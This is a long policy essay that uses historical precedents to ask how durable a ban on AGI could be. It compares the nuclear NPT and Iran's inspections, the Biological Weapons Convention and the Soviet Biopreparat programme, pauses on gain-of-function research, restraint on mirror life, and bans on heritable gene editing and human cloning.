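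Nicholas Miller (2014) found a similar selection effect in sanctions. In the late 1970s, the United States passed laws that cut off aid to countries caught trying to build nuclear weapons. Since then, states that depend heavily on the United States have rarely started weapons programmes, so it has mostly imposed sanctions on states that could withstand them. Sanctions therefore look useless if one counts only the cases where they were imposed, because that count leaves out the states that the threat deterred.

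Researchers also disagree about whether the treaty's offer of civilian technology slows or speeds the spread of nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation and found that states receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially when they faced security threats. Miller argues the opposite about nuclear power in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. A country with an energy programme has more to lose from sanctions and attracts more scrutiny, which makes others more likely to detect secret weapons work. Both effects could be real, since a research reactor supplies plutonium and training, as India's Canadian reactor did, while a fleet of power stations creates dependence, such as Taiwan's on American fuel.

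All these studies are limited by the small number of cases. Only ten states have acquired nuclear weapons, and there have been about seventeen programmes, so reclassifying two or three countries can change a result. The findings about rivals and allies deserve more confidence than most, because the detailed histories of Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa support them.

### Iran after the strikes

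Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a second round of attacks, beginning on February 28, 2026, which killed Iran's supreme leader. By November, the only facility inspectors had visited since the first strikes was the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

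Before the bombing, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs at 25 kilograms each, which matches the estimate by the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi. Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes well over nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 percent, so whoever has the stockpile could do the rest in a small plant. The IAEA also does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit for the first time on the day the war began.

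Diplomacy has not restored the inspections. In June 2026 Grossi said that a deal with Iran gave inspectors access, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026), but an Iranian deputy foreign minister had just said there were no plans to admit them. In July Grossi told a Russian news agency that his general impression was that the uranium was still in the damaged facilities, according to Xinhua's *国际原子能机构：尚未获准进入伊朗核设施* (2026), but an impression is much weaker evidence than a monthly check. By November, Murphy reports, the United States, Britain, France and Germany were complaining that the IAEA had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half.

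That month, Iran's government told the IAEA it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks, but said it remained committed to its obligations. In September, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the treaty, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). By late November, several drafts were waiting for a decision from the country's leaders, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

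The strikes probably set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium by years. They also ended the inspections that tracked how much enriched uranium it had, and gave its leaders a new reason to want a deterrent. Governments that back an AGI ban with threats of force would face the same problem. If they destroyed the sites they knew about, they would find it harder to learn about the rest.

### A treaty under strain

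NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected that sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, never put the draft to the delegates and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

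The deadlocks at the last three NPT review conferences may not mean that the treaty is failing. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each deadlock to a single regional dispute: the Middle East in 2015, Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026. The treaty binds its members even when they can't agree on a conference document, and in 2026 they still said they supported it. In December, the members of a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons agreed on a statement, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Agreement was easier there because no state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty.

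Doubts about American protection may be a greater danger to the NPT than failed conferences. In recent polls, around 70 percent of South Koreans have said their country should have its own bomb, and in 2023 their president said publicly that it might build one if the threat from North Korea grew. In 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should look into options involving nuclear weapons. Neither statement amounts to a weapons programme. But Singh and Way's results suggest that allies hold back partly because another state promises to defend them, so they may reconsider if they stop believing the promise.

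### How far the precedent reaches

The NPT has lasted 56 years, making it one of the best examples of a long-lived restriction. However, governments agreed to it 23 years after Hiroshima, when five states already had the bomb, to stop others from getting one. The great powers accepted the treaty because they kept their own weapons, and they had a selfish interest in enforcing it. The United States, for example, gave up nothing it wanted when it closed Taiwan's reactor.

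A ban on AGI would require the leading powers to restrain themselves as well, so their record on disarmament is a better guide to how they would behave than their record on non-proliferation. The great powers were willing to cut excess nuclear weapons but have so far refused to give up the ones they think they need. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five recognized nuclear powers has given up its arsenal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

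Most states that went without a bomb also had an acceptable alternative. Some relied on an ally's weapons, and others kept the ability to build their own. Japan, for example, has tonnes of separated plutonium and could probably make a bomb fairly quickly. Keeping that ability lets a government reassure its neighbours and still change its mind. Stopping just short of AGI would be much less safe, since a company that close might build it by accident, and inspectors might not notice.

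Nuclear inspections depend on the scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium, and no improvement in design will let anyone make a bomb from a gram of uranium. AI chips are the nearest equivalent to these materials, but better algorithms keep reducing the number a developer needs.

Finally, the treaty could survive North Korea's departure because a tenth nuclear state was dangerous but not fatal to everyone else. Members have belonged to the treaty for a combined total of roughly 9,000 years, and one has withdrawn. If withdrawals continued at that rate, a treaty with 190 members would lose one about every 47 years, or six in three centuries. An estimate based on a single event could easily be several times too high or too low. But even at a third of that rate, a ban on AGI would have to survive two withdrawals over three centuries, and one of the countries that left might be able to build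 AGI.

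## How bans on biological weapons and dangerous biology were kept, broken and lifted

Governments can hide biological weapons much more easily than nuclear ones, so biology is a harder test of whether a ban can last. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and confine its research to defences such as vaccines. His order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), required officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two separately, which let Nixon give up biological weapons while keeping chemical ones.

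Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. He warned that they could start epidemics nobody could control, and many of his advisers doubted that an army could rely on weapons that act slowly and drift with the wind. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and cheap germ weapons would mainly have helped countries without nuclear weapons.

### A treaty without inspectors

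Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975 with no expiry date. According to CISSM (2019), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, no other treaty banned an entire class of weapons of mass destruction for the next two decades. Its members, now nearly 190, promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also promise not to help anyone else do so.

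This wording makes the ban depend on purpose. A laboratory may keep a deadly microbe to develop a vaccine but not a weapon, so an inspector who finds the microbe has to work out what its owners intend. Nuclear inspectors can check whether enough uranium for a bomb is missing, but no comparable quantity exists in biology, because microbes multiply. Vaccine factories and weapons factories also use much of the same equipment.

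The negotiators left inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention because the Soviet Union had long refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory, and American officials doubted that inspections would work anyway. The Americans accepted a treaty they couldn't verify because the United States had already given up its biological weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation of itself. Only Russia has used this procedure. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a biological weapons programme, a claim that others had already debunked, and the Council rejected its request for an investigation.

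### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and it began a huge expansion of this work as it signed the treaty. Scientists had persuaded Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that the country needed to apply the new genetics to weapons. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the Federation of American Scientists' notice of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes the programme as by far the largest and most sophisticated any nation ever undertook.

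In 1973 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organization. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. Estimates of the peak workforce go as high as about 60,000 people.

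Many of these people knew only their own part of the work. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main institutes, thought he was building a centre for basic research. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he understood the truth only once the laboratory was running. Its official business was vaccines and crop protection. But according to a National Defense University paper by Zilinskas, Biopreparat's staff learned about the wider plans from military colleagues who let things slip at work or while relaxing. This gossip stayed inside a country whose citizens could rarely travel or speak freely to foreigners.

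The first serious clue to reach the West came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists found this plausible. Other countries had no right to inspect the city, so they could not settle the argument.

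Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts obstructed them, but the visitors left convinced they had seen a weapons programme. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted the programme existed and ordered it to end. That autumn Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the United States with a much fuller account.

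The Soviet Union and then Russia broke the Biological Weapons Convention for about seventeen years after it took effect. Some of the work continued into the 1990s and may never have stopped. Russia agreed in 1992 to let British and American experts visit its sites, but it never opened the military ones. The US State Department says in its recent annual reports that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

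The Soviet programme is evidence against Yudkowsky's guess that an idea known to 150 people at an AI company would inevitably get out. If its workforce averaged even 20,000 between 1973 and 1989, it accumulated more than 300,000 person-years of work before a senior insider told the West. A government that controls travel and the press can apparently keep a very large secret for a long time. This makes dath ilan's hidden project somewhat more believable, but it also suggests that an AGI ban on Earth would be harder to enforce, since a government could use the same methods to hide that it was breaking the ban.

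Soviet officials also had a reason to cheat that inspections might have removed. Many assumed that Nixon's announcement was a trick and that the Americans were still making the weapons. Alibek later wrote that he believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no programme. The United States had destroyed its stockpile but had no accepted way of proving it. In 1975 a Senate committee discovered that a CIA employee had kept a few grams of toxin against the president's orders. Inspections can catch cheats, but honest members also need them to convince rivals that they have no secret programme to match.

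### The attempt to add inspections

The treaty's members began negotiating a protocol, a binding addition to the treaty, in 1995. The draft would have made them declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and submit to an investigation if another member accused them of cheating. By the summer of 2001, most of the 50 or so governments taking part were broadly ready to conclude the protocol (Sims, 2001, *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*).

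On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. He said it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and business secrets at risk, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). Some delegates wanted to adopt the protocol without the United States. NTI explains that the chairman, Tibor Tóth, decided that doing so would be pointless because the United States had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. That December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* reports that the resulting uproar led the members to suspend their review conference on its last day.

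The United States probably does not deserve all the blame, because several other governments wanted to use the protocol to loosen export controls, and the talks might have stalled over their demands. But industry also had an important effect. American drug companies feared that foreign inspectors would learn their methods, and AI companies would have the same worry about inspectors examining their algorithms.

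It is hard to know whether the protocol would have worked. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than any treaty would give them, yet they took four years to get the government to admit that it had made biological weapons. They succeeded partly by tracing imported supplies that Iraq could not account for, and Iraq made a full admission only after a senior official defected. Inspectors in Russia also did best when a defector had told them what to look for. The protocol's routine visits alone might well have missed a programme like Biopreparat, though they would have made it harder to hide.

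Members have discussed compliance many times since 2001, but the treaty still has no formal system of verification.

### Seven months without recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that looked most dangerous until they could be discussed at an international meeting early the next year.

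The letter had no legal force, yet nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of the scientists knew one another and depended on the same funders and journals. They also expected to wait only a few months. In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, but kept the ban on a few experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into rules for the scientists it paid. It relaxed the rules within a few years, as experience showed that the early fears had been exaggerated.

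Berg and his colleagues also asked for a pause before anyone had much money at stake. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, opened in 1976. By 1985, a similar request would have gone to scientists who had shareholders to answer to. The moratorium was also much less demanding than a ban on AGI, because it only postponed experiments that most participants wanted to do and expected to do soon. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon decided that even this delay was a mistake.

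The Asilomar conference could influence only scientists who did open research. The Soviet Union had founded Biopreparat, a programme to use the new genetics for weapons, a year before Berg's letter. Soviet scientists attended the conference, but their hosts did not know the programme existed.

### Stopping the money for dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function research changes an organism so that it can do something new. The controversial kind makes a virus or bacterium more dangerous, usually to learn how a pandemic might start. In January 2012, after two teams had made bird flu spread more easily between mammals, about forty flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. The pause lasted a year, until the researchers ended it themselves.

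The government imposed the next pause in October 2014. After several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped funding gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. This halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten of them. Scientists with private or foreign money could carry on. In December 2017, after more than three years of expert reports, the government lifted the pause and had a committee review risky proposals one at a time, though very few reached it.

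The Covid-19 pandemic revived the argument because some people suspected the virus came from a laboratory. Stricter rules were due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace them within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that a pause on funding would last until a safer and more enforceable policy was ready. The deadline passed without one, and in September Reason (2025) found signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

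The U.S. Government issued the new rules, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), in July 2026, almost eleven months late. They prohibit federal funding for research likely to produce any of seven results, such as a microbe that spreads more easily or resists treatment, if this could seriously harm society. Research that only might produce such a result needs approval from an independent review body. Earlier rules relied on a list of regulated microbes, while these depend on the possible consequences of the work (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026).

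A rule based on consequences is harder to evade than a list, but someone has to predict the consequences. Scientists make the first judgment about their own proposals, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they report no danger. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years, which is a severe threat to a university but hardly matters to a company that has never had a grant. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require a new law. The policy also doesn't cover purely computational research unless the work involves a foreign institution or country of concern.

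This is one of the clearest cases of a pause becoming an indefinite ban, much as Barnett expects for AI. Officials paused funding in 2025 while they wrote better rules, and those rules made the stop permanent for the most dangerous work. But another president could reverse it just as easily. These are the fifth set of federal rules on such research since 2012, and officials must review them at least every four years.

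### Mirror life

The new American policy also bans funding for mirror organisms, which nobody has made yet. Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse every such molecule. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse everything at once, but scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

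In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries asked the world not to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) explains that immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and might barely respond to mirror bacteria. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could therefore spread through soil and water and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The group could not rule out widespread infections of this kind in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

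Several of the signatories had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had initially doubted that the danger was serious. They now want governments to ban any research aimed at creating a mirror organism, and to block a few of the last steps towards one, such as making a complete mirror genome. They would still let scientists make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. They set no date for ending the ban, but would reconsider it if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was safe.

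Before publishing their concerns, scientists worried about mirror life had mostly discussed them in small private meetings, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Dath ilan's Keepers would have kept the discussion private. The scientists published their reasoning with a 299-page technical report, from which anyone hoping to build mirror life could learn that the idea was worth taking seriously. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) defends openness, arguing that secrecy would fail because the materials and skills are already spread around the world, and that it would make rival governments suspicious, as it did in the Cold War.

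The request has gained a lot of support. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) report in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that a German government advisory committee backed the main findings behind the request, and that at meetings in California and Paris hundreds of scientists and officials supported the need for safeguards. A UNESCO ethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, according to ECOticias, and the Sloan Foundation is among the funders that have refused to pay for such work. So far, most of these commitments are voluntary. The American funding ban carries penalties, but it does not apply to privately funded research.

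Scientists still disagree about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. Participants at a September 2025 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), pointed out that nobody knows whether the bacteria could find enough food in the wild or compete with ordinary microbes. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that some researchers think it unwise to call for a moratorium so long before anyone has shown that mirror life is possible.

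They also disagree about where the ban should begin. One participant at the workshop suggested drawing the line at a mirror ribosome, the mirror-image version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins. Building one would be a major step towards a mirror cell, but it could also make mirror drugs much easier to produce. Another thought it was too early to decide on such measures. Starting the ban earlier would block more useful research, but it would also leave more work for anyone who wanted to break it.

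Two years of compliance is weak evidence that the restraint will last, because nobody could have built a mirror organism in that time. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that building one might take ten to thirty years. Cuéllar and colleagues think a determined effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, which many governments and a few individuals could afford, might succeed sooner. They knew of nobody who was trying in 2025, although Kalra, Crawford and colleagues write that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell.

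The real test of restraint on mirror-life research will come when the work is cheap. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* warns that some people will break any set of rules, and that society can normally limit the damage they do but might not be able to with mirror life. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reported a possible way of detecting mirror organisms, but finding them in the soil would not remove them.

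Kalra, Crawford and colleagues recommend that the United States promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. If the scientists are right about the danger, racing would gain nothing, because a second mirror organism would offer no protection against the first. In Grace's game, this is the case where disaster is so probable that staying out is best whatever the rival does. But a government will stay out for this reason only if it believes the danger is that great. The Soviet Union spent two decades on weapons that Nixon had called uncontrollable, and Kalra and colleagues say that one reason someone might build mirror life is the hope of a weapon they could control.

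### What each restraint asked people to give up

| Restraint | Whom it bound | How long it lasted | What people gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Member states | 51 years so far, with major violations | Weapons that most armies did not want |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Scientists everywhere, voluntarily | 7 months | A short delay |
| Flu researchers' pause | About 40 scientists, voluntarily | 1 year | A short delay |
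| Gain-of-function funding pause | Recipients of American federal money | 3 years and 2 months | 21 projects, ten of which NIH later exempted |
| 2025 order and 2026 policy | Recipients of American federal money | 19 months so far | Research of disputed value |
| Call not to build mirror life | Nobody at first, then recipients of American federal money | 2 years so far | An organism with few known uses |

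The two voluntary pauses held best, and in both a small group of scientists agreed to wait a short time. These pauses are useful precedents for a few companies pausing AI research for a few months, though the companies would lose far more money than Berg's colleagues did. The two pauses provide almost no evidence about a ban lasting decades.

The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted much longer, and most of its members appear to have kept it. That is a considerable achievement for a treaty without inspectors, but most governments had little use for the weapons. The treaty did not stop the Soviet leadership, which wanted them. An AGI ban that relied on promises would have the same problem with every government that thought AGI would be decisive.

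Mirror life is the closest precedent for stopping AGI before it exists. Many of the people best able to create it publicly gave it up at least ten years before anyone could have built it. They could do this partly because ordinary chemistry lets them make mirror molecules, so they would lose little by never making a mirror cell. AI companies would lose much more by stopping short of AGI, because each step towards it gives them a better product to sell.

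## Why heritable gene editing and human cloning have stayed rare

Unlike mirror organisms, edited human embryos have existed since 2015. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had started pregnancies with them. Three children were born, and nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being either, thirty years after the birth of Dolly the sheep. The bans on both practices may explain only part of this apparent restraint.

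Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell. The resulting child can carry the change in every cell, including their own eggs or sperm, and pass it on to later generations. Doctors who edit a patient's genes work on ordinary body cells, such as those in the liver or bone marrow, so the patient's children don't inherit the change. Both kinds of editing usually use CRISPR, which can cut or rewrite a chosen stretch of DNA. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) notes that gene therapies for patients routinely cost millions of dollars each. Editing an embryo could take a single injection into one cell, and one entrepreneur has estimated the price at a few thousand dollars.

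### The rules on paper

Françoise Baylis and three colleagues carried out the fullest survey of laws on heritable gene editing in 2020. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, written by one of the four, reports that 75 of the 106 countries they examined prohibited it, five of them with possible exceptions. Three more had rules too unclear to classify, the other 28 had no relevant policy, and no country expressly permitted it.

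The center campaigns against heritable editing, but the survey was published with the wording of each country's rules so that others could check it. When a critic disputed some entries, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) replied in *Response to Levrier re* that they had classified the texts as written, without guessing how courts might apply them. The count is therefore good evidence of the rules governments have declared, but only weak evidence that they would enforce them.

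Most changes since 2020 have tightened the rules. Japan had relied on guidelines, but in July 2026 its parliament passed a law on edited embryos. Basic research may continue, but researchers must send their plans to the government and wait 60 days before starting, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene edited designer babies*. In *South Africa amended its research guidelines*, Baylis and Hasson (2024) pointed out that new ethics guidelines appeared to make South Africa the first country to permit heritable editing. The council responsible soon confirmed that the practice was still illegal, Metelerkamp (2024) reported in *Ethics changes notwithstanding, creating genetically modified babies is still illegal in SA*. The council later withdrew the passage.

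### How He Jiankui got round the rules

He Jiankui recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He used CRISPR to try to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV rely on to enter cells. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019. The twins' edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, so nobody knows whether they are immune. They also had little need of protection, because clinics can wash sperm so that a father doesn't pass on the virus.

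China had forbidden pregnancies with gene-edited embryos since 2003, but only in guidelines, which *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* notes are less enforceable than laws. The main safeguard was an ethics committee, and He Jiankui's team forged its approval. Because China barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, the team also sent other men to take blood tests in place of the fathers, who had HIV. The doctors who transferred the embryos did not know they had been edited. Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans, and some advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly.

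A court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China then made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison. *China's ethics guidelines* (Zhang, 2024) counts the country's 2024 guidelines as at least the fourth national version of the ban in recent years.

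A few people showed interest in following He Jiankui. A fertility clinic in Dubai wrote to him asking for training. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced a plan to edit embryos so that deaf couples could have hearing children, but Russia's health ministry called this premature, and no pregnancy is known to have followed. Foong (2025) reports in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* that He Jiankui is out of prison and still does gene-editing research, without government support.

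No other birth of a gene-edited child has been announced in eight years, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that none has occurred. An edited child looks like any other, and the public learned about the twins only because a journalist found the trial's registration and He Jiankui then confirmed the births.

### An end date or a list of conditions

In March 2019 a group that included Eric Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, all prominent in developing CRISPR, called for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They thought five years might be appropriate, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). After that, each country could decide for itself, provided it gave public notice, consulted other countries and had broad support at home. *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* (Getz and Dellaire, 2019)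 explains that the proposal would not have stopped laboratory research on embryos or the treatment of patients.

Critics quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* doubted that a moratorium would have deterred He Jiankui, who had acted secretly and against a clear scientific consensus. They are probably right about him, but a moratorium might have had more effect on the scientists he confided in if it had specified whom to inform.

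Other experts preferred to say in advance what evidence would justify a first trial. *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), a report by the National Academies and Britain's Royal Society, concluded that no method was ready but set out a route to limited approval, beginning with couples who had little or no chance of having a healthy child without editing.

Both camps agree that nobody should try heritable editing now, but they differ over what would end the ban. If the ban has a fixed term, opponents of editing have to argue for it again whenever the term runs out. Scientists can end a conditional ban by meeting its conditions, and of those, safety is much easier to measure than public consent.

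The proposed end date for a moratorium on heritable gene editing has kept moving later. The five-year moratorium suggested in 2019 would have ended in 2024. In May 2025, three professional and industry bodies called for ten more years (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). In August 2026, Smith and Hunt argued in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* against any use for at least the next ten years, which moves the earliest date from 2035 to 2036.

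Hunt runs the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose members include companies that develop gene therapies for patients. Another scandal over edited babies could damage their business, and cheap embryo editing might eventually compete with their therapies. So the industry best placed to edit embryos has commercial reasons to support the ban, as well as ethical ones.

### Companies with money but no permission

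In 2025 several American startups revealed that they hoped to edit embryos. One of them, Preventive, has raised $30 million, according to Fortune (2025). Its investors include Brian Armstrong, a founder of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, who is married to Sam Altman of OpenAI. Preventive says it will first find out whether the newest methods are safe and aims only to prevent serious disease. Another of the startups, Bootstrap Bio, has made intelligence a large part of its pitch.

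Cathy Tie, a former partner of He Jiankui, co-founded a third company, Manhattan Genomics. It stopped work at the end of 2025 after the founders fell out, and in March 2026 she launched another, Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin Genomics was testing its method on cells by September. "There is no way to stop this," Tie says in a profile by Kleeman (2026), and so far the dispute between the founders has hindered her more than any regulator has.

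The main legal obstacle in the United States is a rider of about a hundred words that Congress has added to its spending bills every year for roughly a decade. It prevents the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Nobody can lawfully run such a trial without the FDA, so the rider works as a ban. But if Congress failed to renew it even once, a company could ask the FDA to approve a trial. Some observers quoted by NPR (2025) thought the Trump administration might loosen the rules, because it dislikes regulation and supports fertility treatment.

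The companies have also looked for ways around Congress. Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal, according to a Wall Street Journal reporter interviewed in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments. Patents are another barrier. Undark reports that the Broad Institute, which licenses the most precise editing tools, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes. Such a license could bind a company even in a country without a ban.

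At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, the biologist Max Berry said a well-funded team could probably produce a pregnancy abroad within 12 to 24 months. The three bodies behind the ten-year moratorium think it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks. Both estimates could be right, because starting a pregnancy is much easier than showing that the child and its descendants will be healthy.

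### Mitochondrial replacement, a licensed exception

Britain already allows one kind of heritable genetic change, called mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have a few genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in these genes can be fatal. To prevent a child from inheriting them, doctors remove the nuclear DNA, which holds nearly all of a person's genes, from a donor's fertilized egg and replace it with the nuclear DNA from the couple's fertilized egg. The child gets healthy mitochondria from the donor, and a daughter will pass them on.

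The British Parliament legalized mitochondrial donation in 2015, after years of scientific reviews and public consultation. The fertility regulator, which approves each patient separately, licensed a single clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that eight babies had been born to seven women. All the babies were developing normally, although some carried low levels of the faulty DNA.

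*Legal reflections* predicted that the British law would probably lead to permission for editing nuclear genes too. That has not happened in more than ten years, so a narrow exception does not always end the wider ban. But people elsewhere went ahead without licences. The first baby from this kind of procedure was born in 2016 to a couple whom a New York doctor had treated in Mexico, where he said there were no rules.

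### Cloning

To clone an animal, scientists put the nucleus of one of its body cells into an egg whose nucleus they have removed, then transfer the resulting embryo to a surrogate mother. After scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. The United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005, but the United States has never passed a federal law specifically against it. In 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby but never offered evidence.

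The ban on human cloning has held better than the ban on heritable editing, with no confirmed violation and hardly any companies or scientists asking to lift it. It has also faced little pressure, since cloning from adult cells usually fails. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. When a team in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, it transferred embryos made from adult cells to 42 surrogates and got two live births, and both infants soon died. The team did better with fetal cells, but few people want to clone a fetus. Anyone trying to clone an adult human would need dozens of women willing to go through pregnancies that would nearly all fail.

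Companies openly clone dogs for about $50,000, because customers want the clones and most people accept the many failed attempts. Cloning can therefore become a business where the taboo against it is weak. The taboo may not be the only barrier to human cloning, though, since people would object to so many failed human pregnancies even if they had nothing against clones.

### Norms, safety and demand

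Heritable editing may be rare because people think it is wrong, because it is unsafe, or because hardly anyone needs it. The last explanation has the strongest quantitative support. Suppose each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene, and a child becomes ill only by inheriting two. Each embryo then has a one in four chance of the disease. If a clinic creates four embryos, the chance that all of them are affected is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, so the parents can almost always choose a healthy embryo without editing.

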